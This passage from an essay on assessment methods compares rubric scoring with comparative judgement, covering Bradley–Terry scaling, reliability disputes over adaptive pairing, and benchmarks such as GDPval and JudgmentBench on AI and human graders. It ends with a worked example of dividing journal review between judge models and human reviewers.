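Sending every work to a person would be expensive, so a developer needs a rule for choosing which ones to send. A good rule is to send works on which the criteria conflict, because verdicts on such cases in HUMAINE were wrong much more often than verdicts on clear cases.

Disagreement among judge models is a less dependable trigger. Nagl describes a study of Thai bar-exam essays in which three examiners interpreted gaps in the grading rules differently. Of 26 judge models, 22 gave scores that matched or came close to the majority's interpretation, and none reproduced the minority's, though it was defensible. A developer who referred only the cases on which models disagreed could have missed this disagreement among the examiners.

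A person should also judge work that takes an approach the rubric's writer didn't foresee. Suppose a law exam gives 4 points for question A and 6 for question B, and B arises only if the answer to A is yes. A candidate makes a good case that the answer is no, so she doesn't answer B. Grading her out of 10 penalises a legitimate answer, but grading her out of 4 could give her full marks for much less work. Nagl leaves the choice to the examiner, who has to set a rule for such cases.

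### Comparative judgement

In comparative judgement, assessors compare two works and say only which is better. A program then computes a scale from their choices. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012) point out in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement* that an assessor's severity no longer matters. A harsh teacher might give two essays 4 and 6, and a generous one might give them 7 and 9, but both would choose the second essay.

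The usual way to compute the scale is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each work a strength. If essay A has strength a and essay B has strength b, the probability that an assessor prefers A is:

P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

Suppose essay A has strength a = 1.1 and essay B has strength b = 0. Since exp(1.1) is about 3 and exp(0) is 1, assessors should prefer A about 3/(3 + 1) = 75% of the time. If a third essay, C, has strength −1.1, they should prefer B to C about 75% of the time and A to C about 90% of the time. The model can predict how often they would prefer A to C even if nobody has compared the two.

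The program estimates the strengths that make the assessors' choices most probable. Only differences between strengths matter, so researchers usually make the strengths add up to zero. Because each work gets a single number, the model can't represent two groups of assessors who want different things, and produces a compromise between them instead.

### How many comparisons, and how reliable the scale is

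In 2019, Sophie Verhavert and colleagues analysed 49 educational assessments that used this method. Each work had to appear in 10 to 14 comparisons to reach a reliability of 0.70, and in 26 to 37 to reach 0.90. Because every comparison covers two works, judging 100 essays takes 600 comparisons if each essay appears in 12, and 1,500 if each appears in 30. This is feasible for a large group of teachers judging short essays, but not for a journal whose reviewers need hours to read one paper.

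Kinnear, Jones and Davies, in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, name two widely used estimates of reliability. Split-halves reliability compares the scales that two groups of assessors produce for the same works. Scale separation reliability needs only one group:

reliability = (variance of the strengths − error variance) / variance of the strengths

The error variance is the program's estimate of how uncertain the strengths are. If the strengths have a variance of 4 and the error variance is 1, reliability is 0.75.

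This second estimate led to a dispute about adaptive pairing, in which the program chooses works that seem close in strength. Comparing them is more informative than comparing a brilliant essay with a terrible one, because the result is harder to predict. But the program chooses the pairs using early results, which are partly luck. An average essay that wins its first few comparisons is then mostly compared with other early winners, so few later comparisons test whether it belongs among them. Chance differences can therefore increase the spread of scores. If the variance in the example rose to 8 while the estimated error stayed at 1, reliability would appear to be 0.88, although nobody had learned anything more about the essays.

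Tom Bramley simulated adaptive pairing in 2015 and concluded that it had inflated the reliability figures in published studies. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement* describes the dispute that followed, including how the software team tried to fix the problem. According to *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024), the company Digital Assess made its pairing less adaptive, and the largest platform, No More Marking, stopped investigating an adaptive system of its own.

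Bramley's criticism is a good reason to distrust very high reliability figures from adaptive sessions, but not comparison itself. Adaptive pairing still needs fewer judgements to reach the same reliability. An organisation that uses it can have a separate group of assessors judge some of the works in random pairs, then check that the two rankings match.

### Experts compare whole pieces of work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used comparisons to evaluate AI systems on professional work. Professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own jobs, such as preparing a legal document or a spreadsheet. On 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared AI systems' work with a human expert's without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

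The best system, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons. The comparisons were not perfectly blind, since some systems had recognisable habits and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

OpenAI also built an automatic grader from GPT-5 to make the same choices. It agreed with the professionals 65.7% of the time, and they agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. The gap looks small partly because the researchers gave half credit when one grader declared a tie and the other chose a winner, so a grader that always declared a tie would score at least 50%. Counting only the points above 50%, the automatic grader's agreement with the professionals was about three-quarters of their agreement with each other (15.7 points against 20.8).

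The automatic grader did worse on work by OpenAI's more capable models, possibly because it favoured them. It also couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, some of which required internet access or programming languages it couldn't run. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts.

AI systems have improved a lot since then. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had matched or beaten professionals in 70.9% of comparisons. Both the grader and the human experts had agreed most about the weaker systems, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's. The same grader's agreement may therefore be lower than 65.7% on current systems' work, though a newer grader might do better.

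### Comparisons and rubrics on the same works

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested rubrics against direct comparisons of answers on 30 tasks from commercial law. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers to each task at three intended levels of quality (excellent, good and intermediate). Fifty-one lawyers then judged the answers, using an expert-written rubric for some tasks and comparisons for others. Judge models did the same. The table shows how often each judge favoured the answer meant to be better; guessing would give 50%.

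| Judge | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |

Comparisons were also faster. The lawyers typically took 1.9 minutes to compare two answers and 4.7 minutes to score one with the rubric.

But the better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons. To measure the effect of length, Yang and colleagues replaced the weaker answer in some pairs with a new version longer than the excellent answer. When twelve of the lawyers then repeated 300 comparisons, they preferred the excellent answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% originally.

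If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, and nothing else about the pairs changed, the drop is twice the effect of length, because the excellent answers lost an advantage and gained an equal disadvantage. Length would then account for 13.3 points of their original 20.3-point lead over chance, leaving 7 points for everything else. The longer versions may have been better, so the length effect may not all be bias. Still, Claude Opus 4.8's 89% could come largely from a preference for long answers, or for the style of a closely related model.

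The rubric scores may also have been more accurate than the table suggests. GPT-5.4 gave the excellent answers more points for merits than the intermediate ones (10.3 against 9.4), but it also deducted more for faults (3.0 against 1.9). Without the deductions, its average scores put excellent above intermediate on 83% of tasks instead of 37%. If the faults were real, some answers meant to be excellent may not have been better than the intermediate ones.

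GPT-5.4 also agreed somewhat more with the lawyers when both used comparisons instead of the rubric. The average correlation between their orderings of the three levels rose from 0.200 to 0.375, which is still not high.

Rubrics have done better on exams. Nagl describes a study by Cope and colleagues in which GPT-5 graded 205 students' answers from four American law-school finals. Its grades correlated with the professor's at 0.78 to 0.93 when it used the professor's rubric, and at 0.66 to 0.80 with an open prompt. Having GPT-5 use the rubric to compare answers in pairs did no better than having it grade with the rubric. Experts' rubrics also greatly outperformed judgement without a rubric in *RubricBench*, where many of the worse answers looked better.

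Nagl's explanation for the difference is plausible. Students' answers differ in which legal issues they discuss, and a rubric can list those issues. The answers in *JudgmentBench* differed in how well they did everything. Chen and colleagues make the related point in their survey that yes/no criteria separate poor answers from acceptable ones but do little to show which of two good answers is better. In *JudgmentBench*, answers at different levels got the same points on about three-quarters of the criteria. A developer could therefore use a rubric to remove weak works, then rank the rest by comparing them.

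Results for research plans are less clear. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the majority of three experts about which plan was better 75.3% of the time (kappa 0.44). When experts said a plan failed a criterion, three judge models agreed 89% to 98% of the time, but the models also failed plans on criteria that the experts thought the plans met. Agreement about the better plan and agreement about failed criteria are different measures, so the figures don't show which method came closer to the experts. The results do suggest treating a failed criterion as a reason to look at the plan again.

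Whichever method the judge uses, how well it agrees with people also depends on what it is asked to rate. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) had the same five models and three people rate answers to questions about culture. On task quality, the models agreed with people 88% as well as people agreed with each other. On two rubrics that were more subjective, the figures were 58% and 66%.

### What overall judgement costs, and who pays

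The person judged suffers most when nobody can inspect the reasons for a verdict. A student who learns only that her essay lost a comparison can't tell what to improve, or show that the assessor misread it. The organisation also has a problem if it must defend the decision. German examination law, for example, entitles candidates to the essential reasons for a grade, though not to a reason for every point. Examiners must also reconsider a grade themselves if a candidate raises a substantial objection. Writing down the reasons when the decision is made makes this easier, but it takes up reviewers' time.

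With overall judgement, people also know less in advance about what they have to do. This hurts newcomers most, because people with experienced mentors can learn the unwritten standard from them. Comparisons add further uncertainty because an essay's rank depends on the other essays, so one that would have ranked near the top last year may rank in the middle this year. Including some of last year's essays in this year's comparisons can link the two years' scales.

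Bias is harder to find in overall verdicts than in criterion scores. Nagl reports that grades in German state law exams differ by gender and by the origin of candidates' names. If an organisation has criterion scores, it can check whether a gap like this is concentrated in, say, marks for style. With only overall verdicts, it has to run an experiment, as Yang and colleagues did for length. If the organisation doesn't pay for one, the people it treats unfairly are the ones harmed.

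These costs remain when a person merely signs off a model's verdict. EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions, and a model's grade may count as one if an examiner adopts it without real review. Nagl therefore wants the examiner to read every script when credit is at stake, which keeps much of the expense the model was supposed to save.

### Reviewing a short empirical paper

Suppose a journal receives a short paper reporting one experiment, such as the invented study of the reading app. The editor could divide the work like this:

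| Question | Who answers it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Do the numbers in the abstract, text and tables match? | A judge model or program | The editor can confirm an error within minutes |
| Does the paper say how the researchers assigned schools, and where the data are? | A judge model, quoting the passage | The answer is in the text |
| Does the conclusion go beyond the schools studied? | A judge model, then the editor | The model can find the sentence, but may read it too strictly |
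| Which papers should reviewers read first? | A model's overall comparisons | A mistake delays a paper but doesn't reject it |
| Does the evidence support the conclusion? | Two reviewers, separately | The decisive fault may not be on any list |
| Does the result matter? | The same two reviewers | AI reviews were weak on significance in the AAAI-26 pilot |
| What happens when reviewers and checks disagree? | The editor | Somebody has to explain the decision to the authors |

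The model could compare each new paper with six earlier ones on which reviewers had agreed. Using the same six each time keeps a paper's rank from depending on what else arrived that month. The editor should remove authors' names and institutions and ask for each comparison in both orders, which makes 12 requests per paper. If the model changes its choice when the order changes, she counts that comparison as a tie. She should first test the method on old papers, and drop it if it doesn't rank the ones reviewers liked near the top. A journal with 20 submissions a year can skip the comparisons, because the editor can look at all the papers herself.

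The reviewers give their verdicts before they see the checks or the comparisons. The app paper passes every check, and the model ranks it above five of the six earlier papers. But one reviewer notices that the app's maker also wrote the test. She records this under the open item and recommends against acceptance. The second reviewer missed it, so the editor shows him the passage and asks whether it changes his verdict. He says it does, and the editor asks the authors for results on an independent test.

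The study of the contaminated drips, by contrast, would fail the check on assignment, because the doctors did not assign patients to batches, but both reviewers find the evidence convincing. The editor accepts it and writes down why the check didn't apply. When two more papers arrive with tests written by the product's maker, she adds a check on who wrote the test and how closely it resembles the training, and publishes the check in the instructions to authors.
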